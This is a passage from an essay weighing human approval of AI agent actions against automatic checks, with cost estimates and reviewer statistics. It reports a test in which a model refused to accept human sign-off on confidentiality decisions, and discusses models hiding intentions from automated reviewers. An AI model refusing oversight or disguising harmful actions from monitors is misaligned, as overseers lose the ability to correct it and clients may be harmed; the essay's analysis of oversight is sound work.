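It also matters what the person is asked. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had missed, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who knows less about software than the agent does still knows best what they meant. Such a user can answer "Did you want to delete your colleagues' branches?" but may not be able to answer "Is this command safe?"

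### Errors that are rare, catastrophic or deliberate

A good reply to the case against having a person approve every AI action is that preventing a few disasters can be worth many needless rejections, just as catching a few more cancers can be worth many false alarms.

Suppose, with made-up costs, that a company's agents make 100,000 requests a year, 10 of which would each destroy $1 million worth of data. Reviewers stop 13.6% of those 10, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and also reject 3% of the safe requests, at a cost of $20 each in lost time. They reject about 3,000 safe requests and prevent one or two disasters. This saves about $1.4 million, while the delays cost $60,000 and reviewing each request for ten seconds costs another $28,000 at $100 an hour.

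This justifies some check, but not necessarily a human one. Of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check allowed, the testers stopped only 6. If the company already used that check, adding human review of every request would save about $57,000 a year and cost $88,000. If each disaster cost $10 million, human review would again be worth its cost.

The risk of deliberate errors by an AI is a stronger reason to keep a person involved. Error rates from honest mistakes reveal little about an AI that is trying to cause harm, and an automatic check built on a similar model might have the same fault. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's automatic reviewer should not be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions. A human reviewer is valuable here because they are independent of the AI, even if they are less accurate. But people who miss clearly dangerous commands are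 unlikely to notice disguised ones. To guard against deliberate harm, reviewers need few cases, plenty of time and evidence that the AI did not supply. For instance, an engineer could test a proposed change to a power grid on a separate simulator before approving it.

People also need to be able to require a review that the AI considers wasteful. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a test in which a model was deciding which documents lawyers could keep confidential. The model refused to accept human sign-off on every decision, arguing among other things that a 99.1% agreement rate meant review was changing little. At that rate, people would still disagree with the model on about 3,700 of the 412,000 documents in a case it mentioned, and disclosing one confidential letter can badly harm a client. The model may be right that reviewing everything is a poor use of time, but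 if reviews required its consent, nobody could impose one when its judgment was the problem.

Despite its testers' results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if such changes are few enough for people to review carefully. The same users who reject only 3% of requests to take a single action reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind, so they don't prove that people judge plans well, but they suggest that people read them.
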